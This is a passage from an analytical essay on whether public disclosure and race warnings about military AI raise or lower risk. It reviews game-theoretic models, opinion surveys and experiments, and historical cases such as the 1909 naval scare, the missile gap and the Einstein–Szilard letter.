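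Disclosure can affect whether pacing is possible only when the hazard is between the two cutoffs. Below the lower cutoff, firms race anyway, and above the upper one, they can pace however long the lag. Between the cutoffs, Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example by letting an outside evaluator such as METR work inside the company. Whether anyone could check a military laboratory in this way is a separate question.

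Fudenberg and Koh write only that their results "might also apply to US-China AI competition". One reason they might not is that neither firm in the model can conquer the other. A firm that has been cheated can always race in return, and this threat deters its rival from cheating. If a state could use a secret lead to win a war, its victim might not get the chance to respond.

### Waiting for proof that the other has stopped

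Visibility also helps rivals who want to stop altogether. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Amodei said he would prefer a pause if every competitor joined, but that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote him, then describe a simpler game in which two firms advance at the same speed until each permanently stops. A disaster can happen only while at least one is still advancing. Fudenberg and Koh again say only that the model may also apply to states.

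If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, the race has a definite limit. Beyond that limit, the danger of continuing alone outweighs the profit, even if the rival's technology no longer advances. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too.

If news that a firm has stopped takes time to reach its rival, the firm loses ground in the meantime and remains exposed to a disaster that the rival might cause. When the news is slow enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain, although there are also equilibria in which both stop. In one of the paper's examples, a disaster comes after one unit of time on average if the race continues, and the equilibrium without stopping exists only if news takes more than 15 units on average to arrive. Even poor monitoring would rule out that equilibrium in such a dangerous race.

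Faster news can do harm if trust is very low. Suppose each firm thinks there is only an 8 percent chance that the other is rational, rather than a "crazy type" that will never stop. With the same numbers, if news takes more than about 2.3 units of time on average, rational firms can still agree in effect to stop at the same time. If it takes between about 0.6 and 2.3 units, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Below about 0.6 units, stopping becomes possible again. In the middle range, news is fast enough that each firm would rather keep racing until it sees proof that the other has stopped, but too slow for either to risk stopping first.

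In this example, faster news does this kind of damage only if each firm puts the chance that its rival is rational below about 12 percent. Some governments may be that suspicious, but the assumption is extreme. The result is better read as a warning about deep mistrust than as a general case against transparency.

### What a moratorium would require

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask when two states would pause work on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities in nearly every economically relevant field. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. Each state can pause, which is completely safe, or race, which carries a 15 percent risk of disaster if it wins.

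They use the same formula for winning as Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, with 1/σ in place of m, where σ is the uncertainty about the technology. The main difference is that a disaster can be much worse than losing. They measure the harm from a disaster, C, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1.

Suppose the winner takes everything, σ is 0.1 and the two states are equally capable. If C is below about 1.6, both race. If it is between 1.6 and 8.9, mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable, so the states need to trust each other to pause. Above 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does. Doubling σ lowers these thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because racing then gives a smaller advantage.

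A gap in capability can prevent a mutual pause. At C = 2, equal states could pause together, but if one leads by 0.3, the leader pauses and the laggard races. States that agreed to a moratorium because they believed they were equal might therefore abandon it if they learned that one was ahead. The risk of disaster would then be about 3 percent, since the laggard would win only 18 percent of the time. That risk is higher than under a mutual pause but much lower than under a mutual race.

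In this model both states always know the gap. Roussel and colleagues conjecture that uncertainty about it would make a moratorium stable in more cases, but they have not worked this out. They also argue that the perceived cost of losing control, C, is rising, citing opinion polls, open letters and the AI safety institutes that governments have founded since 2023. These are signs of concern, but they do not show whether any government puts C above 1.6.

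### When disclosure helps and when it harms

The models disagree mainly because they describe different situations.

| Assumption | Disclosure tends to lower risk | Disclosure tends to raise risk |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a small lead | Small, because luck matters | Large enough almost to guarantee victory |
| Gap that comes to light | Wide | Narrow, between bitter rivals |
| Chance to respond | Each side can see the other speed up and react | Each side chooses once |
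| Trust | Each side thinks the other would probably stop | Each side is nearly sure the other would never stop |

I would put most weight on the chance to respond, because governments watch each other and change course. After a single announcement of who is ahead, each side knows how hard it has to race. If each side regularly discloses whether its programme is speeding up, each can hold back for as long as the other does. Regular disclosure looks more promising for slowing military AI, provided the danger is serious enough for both sides to prefer restraint.

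For many military uses, disclosure probably makes little difference. Software that improves supply flights, for example, would give its owner a modest advantage, so η is low. Under the 2/(mη) rule, equal rivals choose full safety whenever mη is 2 or less, so even at m = 10 they do so for any η up to 0.2. The models' predictions are more worrying for AI that leaders believe could decide a war.

Scharre estimates that American and Chinese laboratories are six to twelve months apart, which is a narrow gap. If leaders think a few months' lead will settle the outcome, a detailed public comparison could make both sides less careful. If Scharre is right that the advantage goes to whichever military is better at adopting AI, a laboratory's lead is less decisive and disclosing it is safer. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress can itself raise the risk by persuading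 states that cutting corners will benefit them.

In all of these models, the disclosed facts are true and a rival can't learn from them how to copy the technology. Real disclosures can be false, and they can help a rival copy. Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American officials believed they were far behind and built up their own force, and by 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four. Accurate disclosures make copying harder to prevent. Soviet spying probably brought forward the Soviet atomic bomb by a year or two, and a state that reveals enough about its military AI to be believed may give its rival similar help. Disclosing how fast a programme is moving would be safer than disclosing how its systems work, but the rival might not believe claims about speed without some of the technical details.

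## How people respond to race warnings in experiments and surveys

Governments do not take part in controlled experiments, so most of the evidence on race warnings comes from ordinary citizens who answer survey questions or play games for money. In the better studies, researchers randomly assign the message each participant reads. The groups then differ at the start only by chance, so researchers can attribute a large enough difference in their answers to the messages.

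### Three messages about a race with China

Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, tested three messages on 2,000 American adults in June 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT appeared. Every respondent first read that, according to leading analysts, an "AI arms race" was beginning and that the United States and China were investing billions of dollars in AI for surveillance, autonomous weapons and other purposes. A control group of 510 people read nothing further, and everyone else read one of the three messages.

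The nationalist text, a rivalry message, said that some military and industry leaders wanted much more investment to keep the United States ahead, and quoted a leaked official memo comparing China's effort to the Manhattan Project. The war-risk text, a danger message, warned that both countries might rush out military AI that they could not fully understand or control, and quoted Elon Musk calling competition for AI superiority the most likely cause of a third world war. The common-humanity text repeated this warning word for word but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking instead of Musk. Hawking feared that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilisation, but thought that proper management could make it a force for good.

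Respondents then said how far they agreed with two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI so as not to fall behind China, even if this made the race worse. The other was that the country should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of a race, even if this meant giving up some American advantages. The average scores below come from the published answers and can range from −2 (everyone strongly disagreed) to +2 (everyone strongly agreed). They exclude the "don't know" answers, which were about one in eight.

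| Text after the opening | Agree: invest more | Average score | Agree: cooperate | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 49% | 0.62 | 49% | 0.55 |
| Nationalist | 48% | 0.54 | 46% | 0.44 |
| War risk | 46% | 0.43 | 50% | 0.61 |
| Common humanity | 50% | 0.61 | 51% | 0.60 |

Only the war-risk text had a statistically significant effect, and only on military investment. Zhang and Dafoe put the fall in agreement at 27 percent but did not give a unit. They cannot have meant percentage points, because the share who agreed fell by only three points, so they probably meant the relative fall in the average score. That fall is 31 percent in the table, but 27 percent if each "don't know" counts as the average answer.

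The average started not far above zero, so a 27 percent fall is a smaller change than it sounds. The share who strongly agreed with more investment fell from 23 to 18 percent, and the share who disagreed rose from 14 to 20 percent. Even after reading about a third world war, people who wanted more military AI outnumbered those who did not by more than two to one.

The effect may also be partly due to chance. Zhang and Dafoe made six comparisons, testing three texts against the control group on two questions. If no text had any effect and the comparisons were independent, there would still be about a one-in-four chance that at least one looked significant. They corrected for multiple comparisons in other parts of the survey but describe no such correction here. The Hawking text adds to the doubt because it contained the same paragraph about catastrophic accidents, yet its readers supported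 military investment almost as much as the control group did. Perhaps Musk's mention of world war explains the difference, or Hawking's hopeful ending offset the warning.

The nationalist text changed neither answer significantly, and both averages were slightly lower. But the control group had also just read a rivalry message, which said that a race was beginning and that China was spending billions on it. The experiment therefore measured only the effect of adding a second rivalry message, and its result doesn't show that such messages are ineffective. To measure the effect of the first message, Zhang and Dafoe would have needed another group that read nothing about a race.

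Most respondents saw no conflict between wanting more military AI and favouring cooperation. The two answers were almost uncorrelated (−0.05), and the correlation was still weak (−0.12) among readers of the war-risk text. Zhang and Dafoe suggested that campaigners who want less military investment should explain, possibly in opinion articles or videos, that such investment makes cooperation with China less likely. They did not test this message.

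These questions measured what people wanted their own government to do, but the models of rivalry messages depend on what people expect of China. Zhang and Dafoe asked about expectations in a separate part of the survey. On average, respondents thought there was about a 43 percent chance that the United States and China could cooperate on a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. Zhang and Dafoe did not report whether the race messages affected this estimate.

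A small pilot study looked at how a crisis scenario affects expectations of American–Chinese cooperation. Its 42 participants, recruited from an online forum's Telegram channel, estimated the chances of four kinds of cooperation over the next century. About half of them first imagined being a US president whose advisers wanted a military strike because China was about to hand control to a self-improving AI. This group's estimates were 5 to 9 percentage points higher than the others'. It is perhaps surprising that the scenario did not make people more pessimistic, but a sample this small and unusual can only suggest an idea for a larger study.

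### When an adversary already has the weapon

People seem to respond more strongly when they hear that an enemy is building a particular weapon. In 2013 the political scientist Charli Carpenter surveyed Americans to check Human Rights Watch's claim that "killer robots" revolted the public. She recalls in *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016) that a majority opposed such weapons, including a majority of military personnel. Those who were unsure leaned towards caution.

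In *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, Horowitz (2016) started from a version of Carpenter's question and varied the circumstances. He said that once adversaries were already developing and deploying the technology, "all of a sudden those morals qualms ..." (quoted in The Colgate Maroon-News, *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*). He also found more support when he framed the question in terms of costs and benefits than in moral terms, even when he told people that the weapons would be less effective than human forces.

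*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on attitudes to AI, gives figures from a 2015 American online experiment that is probably the same work. Support was 61 percent when the description said that autonomous weapons would protect US soldiers and work better than the alternatives, and 41 percent when it said they were offensive and no more effective. The descriptions differed in both the weapons' purpose and their effectiveness, so the 20-point gap does not show how much each affected support.

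Carpenter disagreed with Horowitz about what his results showed about the public conscience. Horowitz (2016) replied to her criticism in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* and called her survey "path-breaking". Their findings are compatible if people dislike autonomous weapons in general but would accept them under threat. Advocates of a ban can then cite the general dislike, while advocates of a weapons programme can cite the acceptance under threat.

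News about a rival mattered much more in Horowitz's work than in Zhang and Dafoe's, and the reason is not obvious. Zhang and Dafoe's control group had already read about a race, so the nationalist text may have added little. The messages also differed. Horowitz described a weapon that an adversary was building, which gives people a more definite reason to want one than Zhang and Dafoe's general warning about falling behind.

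Attitudes may differ in other countries. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* also describes a Japanese survey by Arai and Matsumoto (2024), in which respondents put more weight on sparing civilians than on sparing soldiers and showed no significant preference for weapons under remote human control over fully autonomous ones. If these views are typical of Japan, a campaign there might work better if it focused on civilian deaths rather than on the absence of a human operator.

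### An experiment that included China

Zhang and Dafoe planned to survey Chinese respondents too, since a race has two sides. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a later experiment that included China but did not test warnings about a race. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each respondent chose between pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. The proposals varied in whether they aimed at innovation or safety, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Because these features varied independently, Lundgren and Tallberg could work out how much each one affected people's choices.

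Across all countries, people were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it put safety ahead of innovation. The other two features mattered about a quarter as much. People preferred safety just as strongly for warfare as for the workplace and policing, and they preferred international rules more strongly for warfare.

Respondents in the United States and China, the two countries that matter most to a military AI race, were less keen on international rules. Americans had no clear preference between national and international regulation, and Chinese respondents preferred national regulation. Chinese respondents also leaned towards safety, but the result was not statistically significant. These country results combine all three uses of AI, so they do not show what Chinese people think about warfare in particular. Still, they suggest that a campaign for international limits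 on military AI starts with less public sympathy in the United States and China than in Germany or the United Kingdom.

### A race played for money

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) used a game to study what people do when a rival really is pulling ahead. Online participants were paired as rival companies developing a technology. In every round, each player chose Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid 1.4 units more, whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each further round. The player who had gone furthest won 100 units.

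The winner might then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback was the group's maximum risk (10, 60 or 90 percent) multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe. For example, if the maximum was 60 percent and the winner had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds, the chance was 30 percent.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main hypotheses before collecting data, and the results supported neither. They expected players to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but the two groups behaved almost identically. They also expected players' general taste for risk, measured with a separate gambling task, to predict Unsafe choices, but it did not. The paper contradicts itself about the 10 percent group, which the researchers added later. A figure caption says this group chose Unsafe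 less often than the other two, but the regression results and the discussion suggest it chose Unsafe more often.

Fernández Domingos and Han got their more interesting results from exploratory analyses of 338 players, which they had not planned in advance. A player was more likely to choose Unsafe if the rival had just done so. In one version of the analysis, the odds rose by a factor of about 2.3, enough to raise a 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe to about 70 percent. This is the firmest of the exploratory findings, and it looks like what one would expect with strategic complements. But the effect was weaker and narrowly missed statistical significance in the form of analysis that the researchers had registered. They also caution that their estimates are associations, because each move depends on everything before it.

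The evidence that players took more risks when they were behind is weaker, despite the paper's title. The effect appears when both the player and their rival had chosen Safe in the previous round, and it is statistically significant only if the analysis accounts for each player's first move. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were ahead were, if anything, more likely to choose it again.

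The game's rules could also explain some of the risk-taking by players who were behind. Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, so someone far behind and likely to lose risked little by choosing Unsafe. Real armies lack this protection, since an unreliable weapon can hurt the side that uses it whether or not that side wins the war.

The most important limit is that reckless players in this game risked only their own winnings, so the game provides little evidence about how people respond to warnings that racing endangers everyone. The simple models predict that a shared danger restrains people less than a private one, but real players might see a common threat and try harder to cooperate. Fernández Domingos and Han list collective risk among the things their design leaves out.

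Their simulations suggest that the first move can matter a great deal. When the maximum risk was 90 percent, the most successful strategy was to start with Safe and then copy the rival. Two players who both do this never choose Unsafe. At 60 percent, the most successful strategy was to start with Unsafe and then copy, and two players who both do this always choose Unsafe. These results assume that successful strategies have a strong tendency to spread. The version that best fitted the real players was much more random, and no single strategy dominated to the same extent.

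Players in this experiment saw their rival's actual choices, progress and accumulated risk but received no warnings, so the copying is evidence about disclosure more than about messages. The players were members of the public acting as companies, and 44 percent were South African. A useful follow-up would repeat the game with a shared risk and falsely tell some players that their rival had chosen Unsafe.

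### Would Americans build autonomous weapons?

Polls usually lack random assignment, but they can still be informative when they ask about the same weapon in different circumstances. In *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, Vigers and Lall report a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project in which 39 percent of Americans supported US development of AI-enabled autonomous weapons and 48 percent opposed it. When asked to suppose that other countries had developed the weapons first, 53 percent supported US development and 32 percent opposed it.

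The 14-point rise in support fits what Horowitz found a decade earlier, although a third of the public was still opposed. The rise may not show exactly how much a rivalry message changes support. Vigers and Lall do not describe the two questions as a randomised comparison, and people who answer both may notice the contrast and feel they should change their answer. The second question also asks people to suppose that other countries have the weapons, whereas a real warning has to persuade them. That may not be difficult, since 87 percent thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within two decades.

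A different question produced a much more dovish answer in the same year. The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) reports that 74 percent of Americans wanted their government to work for an international treaty banning autonomous weapons, with a UN agency to monitor and enforce it. Republicans and Democrats supported this almost equally. The 1,202 respondents had first read a briefing and arguments for and against, which experts from both sides had checked. Most voters don't get this much preparation, so the result is better read as what Americans think after being informed than as current public opinion.

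Someone could easily support both the treaty and the weapons, because a treaty would also bind other countries, while Gallup's second question was about a case in which they had already gone ahead. A person who wants to hold back only if others do would answer yes to both questions. Many Americans may think this way, but the two surveys sampled different people, so the results cannot show how many. Such people could accept both a rivalry message and a proposal for mutual limits, because the two describe different situations. Which policy they support would depend largely on whether they believe other countries will hold back.

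### Leading the race or keeping the rules

Polls about American leadership in AI appear to contradict polls about safety. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) and Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) report how much people want the United States to lead. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) and *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) also report how people respond when they have to weigh speed or leadership against rules.

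| Survey | Question, in short | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, spring 2025 | How important is US leadership in AI, from 0 to 10? | 72% gave 6 or more; 37% gave 10 |
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | How important is it that the US leads in AI? | 43% extremely or very; 34% somewhat; 22% not too or not at all |
| Gallup, 2025 (Vigers and Lall) | Is it important for the US to have more advanced AI than other countries? | 79% yes |
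| Gallup, 2025 (Vigers and Lall) | Keep safety and data security rules even if AI develops more slowly, or go as fast as possible with fewer rules? | 80% keep the rules; 9% go fast |
| Change Research, April 2026 (Swartz) | Stricter rules, even if the lead might go to China? | A majority for stricter rules |

The first three questions mention no trade-off, and roughly three quarters of people say leadership matters at least somewhat. RAND took this as "a resounding yes" to the idea that AI is a contest the country must win, but most people will say it is important to lead in almost anything if they don't have to give anything up for it. The last two questions set leadership against rules, and a majority preferred the rules. How pollsters group the answers also matters. Pew's results could support a headline that 77 percent of Americans think leadership at least somewhat important, or one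 that fewer than half think it very important.

The safety questions have their own bias. Gallup asked about "maintaining" rules, which sounds like common sense, and combined AI safety with data security, which affects people directly. The alternative it offered was to develop AI as fast as possible while cutting rules. A question about letting the armed forces test a new weapon less thoroughly to match China might get a different answer. Change Research did mention China, and the 2,702 registered voters it polled still favoured stricter rules, though Republicans less so than Democrats. Neither question was about military AI, so the 80 percent figure is weak evidence that people would accept slower weapons programmes.

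In a March 2025 Change Research survey, also described by Swartz, a majority of voters supported holding back China's AI development. A majority also preferred stricter rules at home, even if American companies became less competitive. A politician who proposed both export controls and domestic regulation would have majority support for each.

Many Americans already think China is ahead in AI. In Pew's survey, 36 percent said China was more advanced, only 12 percent said the United States was, and a third were not sure. Zhang and Dafoe found a smaller gap in 2018, when 53 percent of those asked about China rated its AI research above average or the best in the world, and 46 percent of those asked about the United States said the same of American research. They warned that exaggerating China's abilities could worsen tensions and called for studies of how accurate information affects opinion.

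Accurate information about AI may not reassure people much if their real worry is China. RAND found that people who were more familiar with AI cared more about American leadership in it but were no more or less worried about Chinese leadership. It concluded that the worry came from broader attitudes to China. This is only a correlation, and people rated their own familiarity. If RAND is right, a warning about Chinese military AI draws on feelings that have little to do with AI.

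### From opinion to government decisions

These studies are better evidence of what the public would accept than of what governments will do. In the United States, a leader who wanted to build autonomous weapons could probably win majority support by persuading people that rivals had them. A leader who wanted a treaty would also find majority support. Public opinion therefore does not settle which policy a government will choose, and leaders have considerable freedom to decide whether to present the issue to the public as one of matching rivals or of agreeing to a treaty.

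The Gallup poll found 80 percent in favour of keeping safety rules in 2025, but Hegseth's memorandum of January 2026 still provided for waiving tests. The two are not directly comparable, since Gallup asked about AI in general. Voters may also care much less about AI rules than about prices or health care, in which case even a large majority puts little pressure on a government. The polls did not measure how many people would change their vote over AI rules.

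Officials may respond to warnings differently from the public because they see secret intelligence, answer for failures of defence, and often know the weapons well. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with high education, high incomes and managerial or professional jobs put less weight on safety than others did. This group resembles the people who run governments more than the general public does, but most of its members have never made a decision about a weapon. Carpenter found that most military personnel opposed autonomous weapons in 2013, which suggests that insiders are not always more hawkish than the public.

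Public opinion is also probably less closely tied to policy in China, as Baliga and Sjöström's work on dictators suggests. Even a perfect experiment on Chinese citizens would therefore be weak evidence of how the Chinese government responds to talk of a race. A more direct test would be to give race warnings to officials in both countries who work on military budgets and weapons programmes, then ask what they expect the other side to do.

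## Publicised arms races and weapons warnings before AI

Nobody has run that test on officials, but governments have often decided which weapons to build after hearing that a rival was racing or that a weapon endangered everyone. Historians can now read many of the documents those governments used.

### The British naval scare of 1909

In early 1909, the British government received reports that Germany had secretly ordered battleships ahead of its published schedule. The ships were dreadnoughts, a large, heavily gunned type that Britain had introduced in 1906, making older battleships almost worthless. The Admiralty, which ran the Royal Navy, had expected Germany to have 13 dreadnoughts by spring 1912. It now expected 17 and thought 21 possible, while Britain would have only 18.

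The forecast soon became public. On 29 March the foreign secretary, Edward Grey, told the House of Commons that Germany's full programme would give it 33 dreadnoughts, the most powerful fleet the world had seen. Le Queux (1909) quoted the speech in *Spies of the Kaiser* to alarm readers about Britain's defences. A press cable in the Papers Past newspaper archive reports that meetings across the country demanded more ships and that an admiral called £50 million a "fleabite" compared with an invasion. The popular slogan was "We want eight and we won't wait."

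Germany had in fact promised two contracts several months early. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the German naval office, admitted this in parliament at the end of March. He said he had wanted a better price and that the delivery dates were unchanged. Neither ship entered service early. The Admiralty had good reports on German shipyards and gun factories but knew little about delays elsewhere, such as late armour from a supplier with a near monopoly. Its head of intelligence thought Germany might finish a dreadnought in little more than two years, but it actually took 36 to 40 months. Germany had ten dreadnoughts in spring 1912 and did not reach 21 until after the First World War began.

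The British government approved four ships immediately and four more "if needed", and eventually ordered all eight. It had ordered two the year before.

Many historians have argued that the naval lobby fabricated the scare. Seligmann (2010), in *Intelligence information and the 1909 naval scare*, disputes this using the Admiralty's own papers. Reginald McKenna, the minister responsible for the navy, was appointed because he was expected to keep spending down, yet he risked his career over the eight ships. In 1913, when there was no longer a scare to sustain, the Admiralty's internal handbooks still described the early German contracts as fact. Seligmann concludes that the cabinet gave way because it accepted the intelligence. The historian Nicholas Lambert has argued more generally that the Admiralty exploited public fear of Germany to get money.

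This dispute is mostly about whether the Admiralty believed its own warning. On either account, a claim about German shipbuilding led to more British ships. The effect of the publicity is harder to judge, because the admirals on the Admiralty's board had also threatened to resign together. The public clamour must have made it harder for ministers such as David Lloyd George and Winston Churchill to keep insisting on fewer ships.

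H. H. Mulliner, whose company made naval guns, played a smaller part in the panic than he does in legend. He told the government in 1906 that the German firm Krupp was expanding its gun works. An Admiralty official asked for confirmation from "an unprejudiced source", and the British naval attaché in Berlin supplied it. Mulliner did not take his story to the newspapers until August 1909, after the panic had begun.

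The scare may have had a lasting effect on spending. A critic in a 1912 newspaper, preserved by the National Library of New Zealand, complained that a successful panic raises spending permanently rather than just once. He was partisan, but his point also applies to the missile gap.

### The missile gap

The "missile gap" was the belief, widespread in the United States from 1957 to 1961, that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 2011), a declassified CIA history, compares the estimate of Soviet launchers in service that American intelligence agencies issued in February 1960 with what later analysis showed.

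| Date | Actual | Main estimate | Air Force estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The estimates were secret, but the Air Force leaked its own, and journalists such as Joseph Alsop publicised them. Democratic politicians, including John F. Kennedy, used the gap to attack President Eisenhower. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, Kennedy preferred the Air Force's figures to those administration officials gave him. Day's *Of myths and missiles* rejects the common story that Kennedy was not informed until he took office. Eisenhower's officials had evidence against the gap from U-2 spy planes, but the National Park Service explains that they could not cite it publicly without revealing its source.

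Khrushchev also helped create the belief in a missile gap, through several boasts like the one about sausages. In February 1959 he announced that Soviet factories were mass-producing intercontinental missiles, and in June a CIA paper treated this as fact. Khrushchev told his son that the number of missiles mattered less than whether Americans believed in Soviet power.

In reality, he had decided to let the Soviet Union lag in missiles for a while. The first Soviet intercontinental missile was large and awkward, and it could not be kept fuelled for long. The military put only a handful into service and waited for a better one. American analysts saw that tests of the missile were continuing and assumed that the Soviet Union would deploy it widely. By September 1960 they had examined about 95 suspected launch areas and confirmed only the test site, but the Air Force argued that the agencies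 were missing the rest.

Satellite photographs and Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for the West, ended the argument. A secret estimate of September 1961, printed in the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), cut the number of Soviet long-range launchers to between 10 and 25. It predicted 75 to 125 for mid-1963, and the true figure was 91. It also estimated that the Soviet Union had 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within reach of NATO targets in Europe, so American allies did face a real threat although there was no missile gap.

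Kennedy had already tripled the rate at which the United States built missile submarines and doubled its capacity to produce Minuteman missiles. The journalist Fred Kaplan said in the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy* that by about March 1961 senior officials understood that any gap was in America's favour. The United States still built 1,000 intercontinental missiles. Kennedy asked his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, why he had to buy so many. The historian Tim Naftali summarised the answer as political, since no one wanted to be blamed if the Soviet Union later sped up. McNamara said on tape that the gap was a myth that "did great harm to the nation".

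Historians give the publicity a good deal of credit for the American build-up but are less sure about its effect on the Soviet Union. Kaplan thought the 1,000 missiles may have spurred the Soviet Union to match them, but noted that others think it would have done so anyway.

Khrushchev seems to have expected his boasts to make the Americans more cautious, as boasts might in a game of strategic substitutes. The Americans built more missiles instead, as one would expect in a game of strategic complements.

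Naftali traced the Cuban missile crisis to the way the gap ended. In October 1961 a senior Pentagon official, Roswell Gilpatric, announced in a speech that the United States was well ahead. The Kennedys had a private channel to Khrushchev, but Naftali found no sign that anyone proposed using it to tell him first. In his view, the public exposure led Khrushchev to put pressure on the United States around the world in 1962, which resulted in the crisis. Khrushchev had other reasons to put missiles in Cuba, including the defence of Fidel Castro's government, so this is only one interpretation. If it is right, an accurate disclosure can still be dangerous when it publicly exposes a rival's bluff.

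### The physicists' warning of a German bomb

The warning about a German atomic bomb was private, which makes it a useful comparison with public warnings. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt that the physicist Leo Szilard had mostly written. The letter said that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible, and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over.

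Szilard and Einstein were right that German scientists were interested in uranium. The German army began a uranium project in 1939, but in 1942 it concluded that a bomb could not be ready in time to affect the war, and the project never achieved a working reactor. The two physicists could not have known this when the project began, and they had good reason to fear a German bomb.

Roosevelt set up a committee, whose first grant for experiments was only $6,000, according to the official American history of the project by Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson. The programme grew much faster after a British study concluded in 1941 that a bomb was feasible. The letter helped to start the American effort, but it probably does not deserve the credit it often gets for the bomb. Fear of Germany did much to sustain the work, but the United States continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945 and dropped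 two bombs on Japan in August.

Einstein described his part differently at different times. In 1947 he told *Newsweek* that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail. (Emery-Xu and colleagues quote this remark as if he had written it to Roosevelt, who was dead by then.) In 1952 he told a Japanese magazine, "I did not see any other way out," according to National Geographic (2017). In 1954 he told a friend that signing the letter was the "one great mistake" of his life, according to The Jerusalem Post's *This Week in History*. His regret, though understandable, does not show that the warning was unreasonable when he gave it.

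Szilard also tried to keep research on nuclear fission quiet. In early 1939 he asked physicists in France to withhold their results, but they refused. American journals stopped publishing such work during the war. APS News (2024) describes a 1946 appeal for the release of research still withheld from those years.

In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving in the Red Army, noticed that articles on nuclear physics had disappeared from recent foreign journals. He had helped to discover the spontaneous fission of uranium, so he knew what research to expect. He concluded from the missing articles that Western scientists must be working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin that the Soviet Union should build one too. Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, a popular account, says that the authorities recalled him from the front in 1943, after intelligence had confirmed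 his suspicion. Soviet agents had been sending reports on the British project since 1941, which probably mattered more than his letter.

Open publication had informed Soviet scientists too. *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR* (Maslov, 1941) urged the defence minister to organise military work on atomic energy, and based its case on recent papers, mostly published abroad. The Soviet government did not start a bomb project then. Secrecy that begins after a field has become famous may be the most revealing kind, because outsiders know what is missing. Flerov would have had much less to notice if the physicists had stopped publishing before fission became well known.

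### Al-Qaeda and biological weapons

Public warnings about a weapon can reach people who find the weapon appealing. In the 1990s, American officials and experts warned repeatedly that terrorists could make biological weapons. In November 1997, Defense Secretary William Cohen, who wanted the public to take the threat seriously, held up a bag of sugar on television to show how little anthrax it would take to devastate a city.

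Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the leader of al-Qaeda, drew a different conclusion. In April 1999 he wrote a memo to a senior colleague proposing work on chemical and biological weapons. The journalist Alan Cullison found the memo on a computer he bought in Kabul in 2001, and described it in *Inside Al-Qaeda's Hard Drive* (2004). Al-Zawahiri wrote of these weapons that "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly worrying that they were easy to make from materials anyone could get.

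Al-Qaeda then started a small programme. The 9/11 Commission reported in 2004 that a member with scientific training, Yazid Sufaat, spent several months in 2001 trying to grow anthrax in a laboratory near Kandahar airport. The American invasion of Afghanistan that autumn ended the work, and al-Qaeda is not known to have produced a usable biological weapon.

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote *Racing to the Precipice*, calls this kind of risk an "attention hazard". It arises when drawing attention to an idea increases risk even though the idea is already public. Someone who wants to do harm has too many options to investigate them all, and a warning from well-informed people shows him which one they fear most. Flerov similarly learned what was important from what the Americans had stopped discussing.

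Milton Leitenberg, a historian of biological weapons, argued in 2005 that exaggerated official warnings had helped to provoke the interest they were meant to guard against, and the memo is his best evidence. It is unusually direct, because people rarely write down where they got an idea, but it is one sentence by a man trying to persuade a colleague. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo's 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway had also already made unconventional weapons famous, independently of American officials. The memo is therefore good evidence that the warnings affected al-Zawahiri's thinking, but weaker evidence that al-Qaeda would have ignored these weapons without them.

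### Fallout and the test ban

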